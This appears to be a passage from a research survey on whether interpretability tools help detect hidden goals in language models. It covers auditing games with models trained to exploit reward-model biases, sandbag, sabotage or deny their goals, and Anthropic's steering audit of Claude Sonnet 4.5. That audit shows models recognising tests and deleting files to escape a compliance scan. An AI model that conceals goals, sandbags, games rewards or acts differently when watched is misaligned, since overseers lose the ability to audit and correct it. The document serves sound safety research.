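Smith and colleagues could not say why the SAE features themselves did so poorly. Perhaps harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, or perhaps the SAE had failed to learn the right ones. The SAE may also have learned features for accidental patterns in the data along with the real signal, in which case limiting a probe to a few features would not stop it from relying on those patterns. The results made them less sure that even a perfect SAE should outperform a linear probe on this task.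 The experiment is good evidence that a developer who wants a monitor for harmful requests that needs little compute should start with a linear probe, but weaker evidence about whether SAEs find a model's real concepts. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

### The same contest on 113 datasets

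A single task might have suited SAEs badly, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated their core experiments on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE probe, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers that worked directly on the activations.

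They did not ask whether an SAE probe ever won, since with enough tasks and enough versions of the probe, one is bound to win sometimes by luck. They imagined an engineer who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on a set of validation examples, and then uses it on new data. For each task they calculated

benefit of SAEs = (test score of the method chosen when SAE probes are available) − (test score of the method chosen when they are not)

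Having an SAE probe as an option can make results worse. Suppose a linear probe scores 0.90 on both the validation examples and new data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation examples and 0.88 on new data. An engineer who chooses by validation score will pick the SAE probe and get a score on new data 0.02 lower than the linear probe's.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, and thought SAEs would be more useful in harder conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Because the validation labels were no longer reliable in the flipped-label test, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear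 probe. SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. On eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

One of the failures occurred because a feature that appeared to represent living rooms did not respond to the phrase in French. When the researchers used the feature to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, it scored 0.99. The score dropped to 0.64 when they translated the test sentences into French. They also tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the feature was most active on the English words and not active at all on the French ones. Anyone relying on the label "mentions of living rooms" would have expected the feature to work in both languages.

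Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that SAEs had a slight advantage at detecting misuse of biology. Their SAE probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while most probes use only the activations at the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues let their own SAE probes use the whole text too, the share of datasets on which SAEs outperformed the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then built a stronger baseline that could also use the whole text, and the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from comparing SAEs with a weak baseline.

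This happened repeatedly. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", but the improvements disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline. They add that they really wanted SAEs to win. Nanda was the study's senior author, and he and Rajamanoharan also worked on the harmful-intent experiments, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. But neither had any obvious reason to want this outcome.

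Newer SAE designs might do better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. They present their study as one rigorous data point, not a case against SAEs in general. They also accept that even a list of a model's true features might help a probe only slightly.

### Steering, and a partial reversal in 2026

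*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection, and included methods that don't use a model's internals. Potts, whose sympathetic assessment of the sceptics came up earlier, was a co-author. The researchers took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features and had a language model write 144 training examples for each. They then tried to detect each concept in new text and to make two versions of Gemma 2 include it in their answers.

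Another language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it included the concept (c), whether it followed the user's instruction (i), and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which punishes a method for doing badly on any one of them. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every line but ignores the question scores zero.

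| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
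| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Simple methods that read activations were the best at detecting concepts, but only by a small margin. Asking a language model whether the concept was present worked nearly as well, as did a classifier that only counted words. The classifier's high score suggests that many of the concepts were easy to spot from vocabulary alone, so the detection results provide little evidence about subtle concepts such as an intention to deceive.

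The steering results are worse for interpretability as a whole. Prompting the model to mention a concept worked far better than adding any of the usual vectors to its activations. Only ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for both detecting and steering a concept, came anywhere near the fine-tuning methods. Methods that detected concepts well often steered poorly. The linear probe, for example, ranked close to the top for detection but near the bottom for steering. Wu and colleagues attributed part of the SAEs' poor results to their labels, which another language model had written and which tended to describe single words instead of broader ideas.

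Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up that suspicion about the labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest. They kept up to 50 of the best matches in each case, tuned the steering strength for each feature separately, and scored the results as AxBench does. On several forums, the features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but prompting still did better.

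SAE steering scored nearly as well as prompting on whether an answer included the right topic, so the features usually did what their new labels implied. Most of the remaining gap came from the lower quality of the rest of the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product than in research.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result counters the criticism that SAE features have little effect on behaviour, but it doesn't quite reverse AxBench's findings. Wu and colleagues started from a concept and tested how well each method could produce it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started from a large pool of features and tags and kept the best-matching pairs. An engineer who needs a particular concept may therefore find no good feature for it. The LoRA score also comes from the original benchmark, whose concepts were more awkward. Prompting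 improved when Jørgensen and Hansen switched to simple tags, and LoRA might have improved too.

### Plausible results from random networks

A tool can also fail an easier test by reporting a finding where there is nothing to find. Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has many similar false findings. Probes, sparse autoencoders, maps of important inputs and even experiments that alter a network's internals can all yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

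Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which other computations might have produced the same observations, test their explanation against those alternatives, and report how uncertain it is. A researcher who claims that a circuit performs addition, for example, would have to show that the evidence favours addition over some specific alternative. They also point out that several explanations may fit the same observations equally well, in which case more data of the same kind won't show which one is right.

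In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on trained models. They compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs in which they had fixed either the directions of the features or the pattern of their activity at random values. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at classifying text from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at changing a model's behaviour through its features.

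Either the trained SAEs had learned little that was meaningful, or the usual scores can't detect what they had learned. Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that the scores are not enough to certify an SAE's features. That conclusion is fair, because the handicapped SAEs could still learn whatever the researchers had left free. Marks's informal comparison showed that some measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. But a high interpretability score means little without a random baseline's score for comparison.

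### Concepts nobody thought to look for

All the comparisons with simpler methods began with a concept the researchers had already named. They needed labelled examples of it, at least to score the results. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has no such examples, and examples of deception are scarce even when the auditor knows what to look for.

The experiments also covered a narrow range of tools. The four main studies of detection and steering all used Gemma 2 and SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, though Kantamneni and colleagues also used another collection for Llama. A flaw specific to Gemma Scope could therefore affect all four. None of them tested whether tracing a circuit helps repair a model.

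These experiments also do not show that linear probes will keep outperforming other methods. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines familiar concepts in new combinations. In its toy example, the training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. SAEs failed to recover the missing pair even when trained with the correct answers, and linear probes can also fail under superposition. Sparse coding, which runs a new search on each input for the few concepts that best explain it, recovered all three pairs. The example is tiny, but a dangerous request is also, roughly, an unusual combination of ordinary concepts.

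Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer the fullest defence of SAEs against the negative results. They accept that SAEs may be a poor choice when someone already knows the concept, and find this unsurprising. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a classifier that uses the reconstruction is at a disadvantage. Prompting steers well because developers train models to follow instructions. But an SAE can produce a list of concepts that nobody has specified, which a linear probe can't do.

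They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. One of their two main examples is a method for generating hypotheses, in which researchers train an SAE on a collection of texts and look for features that predict an outcome. An SAE trained on news headlines learned features for protests, "how to" questions and economic inequality, and researchers could then check which ones went with more clicks. An SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress learned features such as criticism of Congress for failing to act, which researchers could compare with the speaker's party. The other example is Anthropic's work on what a model represents while it does a sum or after it has written the first line of a poem.

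The hypothesis-generation work is more about collections of text than about models, so its relevance to safety is indirect. Anthropic's work concerns a model's own computation, but how an engineer could use the findings is less clear. Smith and colleagues regard hypothesis generation and possible uses in auditing as "signs of life", though they find the overall shortage of positive results worrying.

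They also had a small success of this kind in their own project. Among the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, they noticed one that seemed to represent question marks. In their data, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well just by checking the punctuation. They cleaned up the formatting before running the comparison in which a linear probe, trained on the cleaned data, beat the SAEs. They weren't sure they would have caught the problem without the SAE, except by reading through the prompts by hand.

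Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries with SAEs, then tested whether a simpler method could have made them too. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one SAE feature distinguished the two with a score of 0.82 but responded mostly to punctuation. This led the researchers to a flaw in the dataset, in which the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They then ran an ordinary linear classifier on 2.8 million words and word fragments from other sources, found that it was also most active on punctuation, and concluded that it could have led them to the same flaw.

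They found another case in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels really were ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, they disagreed with 25% of the labels. An ordinary classifier trained on the faulty labels could also pick out many of the errors, but the SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

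In both datasets, the researchers went back to the simpler method after an SAE had shown them where to look. They showed that a linear classifier could have revealed the flaws, but not that somebody using one would have noticed them. A linear classifier also combines many clues into a single score, while an SAE separates them into a list that a person can read. To find out how much this helps, researchers would have to compare the tools in something like an auditing game.

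### What should count as success

In the 2026 position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues broaden Casper's standard. They call work actionable if its insights about a model lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They do not demand this of every project, and they describe exploratory work as imperative for the field.

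They grade work on two scales. The first is how concretely the work specifies an action, from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to full instructions. The second is how well anyone has tested whether the action helps. Early work on circuits scores low on both, though it gave later researchers something to build on. The study that taught new chess ideas to expert players scores high on both, as do methods that correct a stored fact by editing a model's weights.

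Under their checklist, a method that is claimed to be useful should beat standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, keep working when the setting changes, and have its intended effect without damaging the model's other abilities. Any explanation should be useful to its intended audience. Judging by the evidence from Gemma 2, steering with SAE features does not beat prompting, and the harm it does to the rest of an answer also counts against it. The question-mark feature, however, fits the definition of actionable well, because it led Smith and colleagues to change their dataset, and they doubted that they would otherwise have known to do so.

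That discovery was a by-product, and Orgad and colleagues argue that the field gives researchers little reason to pursue such uses deliberately. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that it helps anyone, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable.

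## Blind tests on models with hidden goals

The comparisons between sparse autoencoders and simpler methods mostly left out cases where an auditor doesn't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. Auditing games come closer to this, because auditors have to find a planted fault without knowing what it is.

### How an auditing game works

The organisers train an ordinary language model to behave in a particular way, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. Researchers call the result a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. The training data can be example conversations in which the model behaves this way, or invented documents about a model that does. After this training alone, models often admit to the behaviour when asked, so organisers usually train them again to deny it. They also check that the behaviour still occurs.

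The auditors then receive the model without an explanation. Some may only be able to chat with it, while others can also read its activations, search its training data or train it further. When their time runs out, they say what they think is wrong, and the organisers compare this with the behaviour they planted. If everything else stays the same, the value of a tool is

uplift = (share of audits that succeed with the tool) − (share that succeed without it)

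This measure is demanding because an SAE gets no credit for revealing a highly relevant feature if the auditor overlooks or misunderstands it.

### Anthropic's game with four teams

Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game and described it in March 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The goal they planted concerned the reward model, a second network that scores a language model's answers during training in place of human judgement. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and the organisers wanted a language model that would exploit those mistakes to get high scores and hide that it was doing so.

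In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain how Marks's team planted the goal. The team first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that give a country's population in brackets or recommend a film. It then trained the model on example answers and used reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others, to teach it to exploit the biases and hide the goal. The team left a few biases out of this later training. A model that exploited those too would be pursuing a general goal rather than just repeating habits it had practised.

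One of the invented biases was that reward models gave extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so hiding its goal helped the model achieve it.

Three of the four teams of human auditors found the hidden goal. They had several techniques available, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski et al., 2026) reports that teams identified the goal by using SAEs to inspect which features were active. Marks's team also found two black-box methods that sometimes revealed information about the biases. Having the model write the user's next message instead of its own did so in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a passage about an assistant that behaves strangely did so in 11.4%.

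An auditor can make up for these low rates by sampling repeatedly. If samples are independent, 100 samples with the first trick give about a 70% chance of at least one revealing answer (1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰), and 20 samples with the second give about a 91% chance. The auditor would still have to recognise the answer as important.

The result is often cited as a success for interpretability, but access to the model's internals came together with access to its training data. The SAE was trained on the planted documents, so it was likely to learn features for reward-model biases. Auditors could also search the documents directly and find descriptions of the biases the model was exploiting. Training data wouldn't normally contain such descriptions of a goal that arose by accident, and an outside auditor might not have the data at all. There were also only four teams. If each had an even chance of winning,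 at least three would win 31% of the time.

### Repeating the game

Human auditors can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an AI agent that could play it repeatedly from the same starting point. The agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. In one example, it used the interpretability tools to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this.

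On Marks's model, the agent succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fix on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Much of the gain may have come from making more attempts, since four independent attempts with a 13% success rate would include at least one success about 43% of the time.

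Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to winning. This is better evidence for interpretability than the result from four human teams, but it doesn't show how well the agent would do on a model whose training data contained no such documents. The researchers also developed the agent on the same game they used to test it and warned that this could make the results unrepresentative. A different Anthropic agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to read many transcripts to pick them out.

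The replication by Sheshadri and colleagues partly addresses the problem with the SAE. They planted the same goal in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B and used a publicly available SAE that had never been trained on the planted documents. Both black-box tricks failed almost completely on their version. But among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's answers, they found one that also responded when the model exploited a bias, whether by adding needless decimal places or encouraging the user to vote.

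That feature would have been hard to interpret for an auditor who didn't know the planted goal. In the original Llama model, it responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so its usual label would have been misleading. The researchers knew the goal when they examined the feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team find the goal.

### Getting a model to reveal a secret

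*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared tools on three smaller secrets. One model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. Another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The third gave advice that assumed the user was a man (or, in another version, a woman) but denied knowing the user's gender. For each secret, a smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess what the larger one was hiding.

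The researchers first gave the auditor ordinary conversations. Its guesses generally improved when it also saw SAE features or the results of a logit lens, a method that shows which words a model's middle layers would predict. To check that the improvement came from the secret, the researchers took the same readings from a copy of the model without it. Those readings generally didn't help, and sometimes misled the auditor.

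They then asked each model about its secret directly. The best method was now a black-box one called prefilling. The auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as an announcement that it is about to reveal its secret, and lets the model continue. Prefilling and another method, having the model write the user's side of the conversation, succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Methods that read activations still beat reading the answers alone on those two secrets, but by a smaller margin. No method worked well for the secret word.

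Cywiński and colleagues suggest this happens because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations. An auditor would do better to read the activations while the model is using the secret. Prefilling has its own practical limitation, since ordinary chat products may not let an outsider write part of the model's answer.

### AuditBench

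Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran the largest comparison of this kind. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, including loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, encouraging users to become emotionally attached, and cheating on programming tests. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The milder method taught the model to copy answers that gave nothing away, and the stronger one also penalised answers that confessed.

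An AI agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Chat alone succeeded 35.5% of the time. Adding prefilling or similar black-box techniques made almost no difference, because the agent seldom used them well. When another language model wrote many varied prompts for these techniques and returned all the answers, the success rate rose to 51.6–58.0%, depending on the technique.

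No tool that used the model's internals did as well. The researchers tested five, including SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering vector and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, these tools helped only with the easiest group of models.

| How the organisers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the five internals tools, compared with chat alone |
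|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Milder | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Example conversations | Milder | About the same |
| Invented documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Each chat-only figure behind the table comes from 224 audits, so chance could move it by around three points. The losses in the last two rows may mean little, but they don't support the usual argument for developing internals tools, which is that they become more valuable as models get better at hiding things. Black-box tools didn't solve the hardest cases either, since no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points in the last group.

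The averages hide large differences between tools. Activation oracles did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours in the easiest group, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little anywhere. A steering vector meant to make the model more honest cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often made models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

Even when a tool produced a relevant clue, the agent often didn't use it. On the models that cheated at programming tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect it may narrow as agents improve.

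The best black-box tools also had a design advantage. They used a model to write prompts, and the agent could send that model a hint to follow up a suspicion. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools only reported on activations from 50 fixed, general prompts. The results favor the black-box tools as built, but they are weaker evidence about how well internals tools could work with the same support.

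### Adding models with nothing to hide

An auditor who knows that a model has a planted fault can keep guessing until something fits, but real auditors must also be able to conclude that a model is fine. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, included innocent models in a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests. The innocent ones could have odd habits that made them look suspicious.

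The auditors spent 160 hours on the first phase and classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one model that was sandbagging and wrongly flagged all three that weren't. In the second phase, when they could also train the models, they got two out of five right, which is still worse than guessing.

Black-box tests were unreliable. Linear probes for deception did better and correctly identified one sandbagging model, but they also flagged models that weren't sandbagging. The auditors found the probe readings hard to trust because they had no good way to calibrate them. The game therefore offers some support for examining model internals, but not for relying on a probe alone. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after they knew which models were sandbagging, and they don't treat that success as strong evidence that SAEs would have helped during the game. With one team of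 auditors and so few models, they also couldn't estimate how often each method fails.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a better result on an easier test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A human auditor working with an AI agent examined three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. The auditor identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the harmless models. The test was easier because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

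### How realistic planted behaviours are

Training a hidden behaviour into a model can leave traces that make the behaviour unusually easy to read from the activations. Cywiński and colleagues found this in an early version of their secret-word experiment, in which they trained the model on only a few hundred conversations, all about the secret. The model's activations became biased towards the word, and tools that read them worked unrealistically well. When the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the tools became much less successful.

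Szablewski and colleagues planted the same behaviours in models using several training methods, and made sure each behaviour was equally strong whichever method they used. Activation oracles worked much better on some of the models than on others. The method that produced the most readable models varied with the behaviour, the tool and the underlying model, so researchers can't correct an optimistic score by subtracting a fixed amount. However, a method the researchers call integrated training often produced models that were harder to interpret.

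*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes choosing training methods for realism as well as for the strength of the planted behaviour. Its measures of realism correlated with how easily auditors could find the behaviour, but the experiments didn't show that one caused the other. Researchers could also train models to score well on the measures without making the models more realistic.

Another solution is to study behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent look for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models' answers to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B wrongly described the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made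 the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused most of the mistakes.

The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction test. Another agent read the conversation and estimated the probability that an edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if it changed it by no more than 15. Some agents could also consult an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences.

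None of the three tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours. The result held for two models under study and for prediction agents from three companies, even after the researchers had another AI model spend a night improving the instructions and settings for each tool. The tools did influence the agents, sometimes leading them to the right answer and sometimes misleading them. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked the two as cause and effect. For edits that had worked, the natural-language autoencoder's output contained such a link in only 0.6% of cases.

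This is the strongest evidence so far that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones, but the new test differed from auditing games in more than whether the behaviour was planted. In an auditing game, the auditor has to discover a behaviour that the model conceals, whereas in the new test the behaviour was already visible in the conversation and the agent had to predict what would stop it. Reading activations might help with the first task but not the second. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded steering and other tools that change activations, because an agent could have used them to run something close to the experiment whose result it had to predict.

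Planted behaviours such as sandbagging can also be harder to detect than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal this in its chain of thought, or it might adapt to the auditors' methods and be harder to catch.

### What each side concludes

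Supporters of auditing games argue that researchers should practise on planted goals before dangerous ones appear. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, told VentureBeat in *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* that he wanted to study hidden objectives as much as possible in the laboratory first. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that tools for examining a model's internals could complement prompting on some models, but they conclude that black-box tools worked best overall.

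Segerie's objection that simpler methods would do the same job depends on whether interpretability tools find faults that simpler methods miss. In AuditBench, one of the easiest models to audit was sceptical about regulating AI. Chat alone identified this in 1 of 16 audits, and adding an SAE raised the number to 8. An activation oracle succeeded in 14 and two of the black-box tools in 15 each, which suggests the SAE added little that an auditor couldn't have got another way. No internals tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, while having another model write prompts for the user's side of the conversation led to success in 15 of 16 audits. The sandbagging probes and the feature in the replicated model suggest that internals can sometimes reveal what black-box tests miss, but the first result comes from a handful of models and the second from researchers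 who knew the answer.

Barez and colleagues also report that activation oracles and similar tools have not clearly helped AI auditors, and treat improving these tools as an open problem. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* agrees that extracting a hidden goal is a good test of understanding and lists it among the tasks where SAEs have been useful. The team still judged that SAEs were not useful enough to justify the field's effort on them.

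## Use of interpretability on real models before and after release

In 2023, critics could say that no developer had publicly reported using an interpretability technique on a leading model that people were using. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document describing the new model and its safety tests, reported a release audit that included such techniques for the first time. Anthropic now regularly examines the internals of its new models, and Google runs probes inside Gemini. Most of the evidence about how well this works comes from the companies.

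### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tests its models on honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model plays an assistant that has been passing a company's private techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but during a maintenance window the model can delete the files without leaving a record. On 100 prompts of this kind, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 never did.

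Sonnet 4.5 also wrote more than 80% of the time that the scenario looked like a test. Anthropic had noticed that models rarely act harmfully after writing this. The perfect score could therefore mean that the model had improved or that it had recognised the test. Researchers could have excluded the answers that mentioned a test, but that works only if a model mentions the test every time it recognises one.

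The team looked for signs of unspoken suspicion by training a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot of the model taken late in training, then comparing the model's features in an early snapshot with those in the finished version. On the tests of misbehaviour, several of the features that had grown most were about fake, fictional or machine-generated text.

The researchers then tried to suppress the suspicion. They wrote pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one stating that the assistant was being tested in a simulated conversation and one stating that it was talking with a user. They used the difference between the activations at the end of each prompt as a steering vector, which they subtracted from the model's activations throughout the text.

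The researchers steered the model with 14 directions, four from contrasting prompts and ten from SAE features. All of them made the model mention tests less often. Most gave misbehavior rates of zero or between 1% and 5%, and the highest rates were 8–9%. In the compliance scan scenario, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the files. The unsteered model had refused to delete them and had not mentioned a test, so a filter for stated suspicion would have missed this case.

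Google DeepMind cites the episode as a success for interpretability researchers, who partly repaired Anthropic's way of evaluating a leading model after it had broken down. The Google team also describes Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic found no evidence of this strategy. It suspects that recognising a test simply makes the model's ethical principles more prominent, because the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and seldom pursued its own goals. Under either explanation, the unsteered test could make the model look safer than it would be in use.

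### Whether steering revealed the misbehaviour or caused it

Any strong enough change to a model's activations can damage it, so the 8% might be a side effect of such damage. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty of the method. Anthropic's main safeguard was to subtract ten randomly chosen SAE features of the same size as those it was studying. Doing so reduced the talk of testing less and produced no misbehaviour. That is good evidence against general damage, though the random features were not matched in size to the vectors from contrasting prompts.

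A random direction can't rule out a more specific side effect, in which the steering vector mixes two concepts. Suppose that

**v** = 0.8**t** + 0.3**e**

where **t** stands for being tested and **e** for ethical caution. Subtracting **v** would then make the model both less suspicious and less ethical, and the second change alone could explain the misbehaviour. Anthropic couldn't exclude this, but thought it less likely because none of the contrasting prompts mentioned good or bad behaviour. The model may still have linked the two concepts by itself, since it had trained on scenarios much like these honeypots.

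Applying the same vector where the model does not suspect a test could help separate the explanations. If misbehaviour rises there too, the vector must be doing something other than removing suspicion. Anthropic's tests include a rough version of this comparison. In scenarios about financial crime, the model mentioned a test only 10% of the time, and steering never made it misbehave. In scenarios about sabotaging research, it mentioned a test every time, and steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent. The pattern fits the theory that suspicion was holding the model back, but the increase comes from only one or a few of 50 prompts, and the financial scenarios may have been less tempting.

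A stronger check would use a model whose behaviour outside of tests is already known. Hua, who worked on a similar project at MATS, trained models to act differently when they are being evaluated. If steering such a model reproduces the behaviour it was trained to show in ordinary use, and nothing worse, researchers have reason to trust the method.

Anthropic also looked for evidence that didn't depend on steering. It sampled ten answers from an earlier snapshot, which occasionally misbehaved, to each of the 100 honeypot prompts. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the unsteered activity of the suspicion features predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly. The features therefore probably have some influence on ordinary behaviour but explain little of its variation.

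Recognising tests seems to account for only part of Sonnet 4.5's measured improvement over Sonnet 4, and the results don't suggest that the newer model was secretly worse. On the honeypots, Sonnet 4.5's highest misbehaviour rate under steering was two or three prompts in a hundred below Sonnet 4's, too small a gap to mean much. On research sabotage, however, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time, far more often than the steered Sonnet 4.5.

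### How much the simplest tool won by

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) told an audience that the method that worked had been "incredibly stupid", and that years of work towards near-complete understanding had contributed nothing useful to it. Google DeepMind also stresses that SAEs did not beat a vector from a single pair of prompts, despite the effort the field had put into them. The steering worked even though the researchers never understood much about why Sonnet 4.5 behaved as it did. This is the strongest point critics can draw from the case, because it suggests that safety teams could have had the same benefit without most of mechanistic interpretability.

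The comparison was not careful, though, because Anthropic tuned the steering strengths by trial and error and scaled the two kinds of vector differently. In a second experiment, an AI auditor held longer conversations with the model, starting from 50 prompts. Two directions stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour, one of which was an SAE feature for fake or suspicious content. The SAEs can fairly be called no better than the simple method at steering, but they also helped with the diagnosis by supplying some of the evidence that unspoken suspicion was growing, and that counts in their favour.

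That diagnosis did not strictly need a model's internals. Anthropic noticed the suspicion first in the model's own words. It also used a method that compares only the scores that two models give to each possible next word:

amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)

If a word scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, an α of 1 raises its score to 3. This exaggerates whatever has changed between the models. When Anthropic applied this method to Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4, the amplified version more often mentioned that it was being tested, and often did so sooner. The comparison requires the full list of scores from both models, so an ordinary customer couldn't run it, but it doesn't involve looking at activations.

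Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, also could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates came partly from evaluation awareness. According to a system card passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic withheld the full results of some tests of its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model so often said it was being tested. Anthropic could make that decision by reading the model's outputs alone.

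Steering confirmed the doubt and also gave an estimate of how the model might behave without it. The obvious black-box alternative is to write more realistic scenarios, which Anthropic also recommends. Google DeepMind expects writing them to become very difficult as models get better at spotting tests, and considers steering a useful complement because it has different weaknesses. That seems a reasonable case for keeping both methods.

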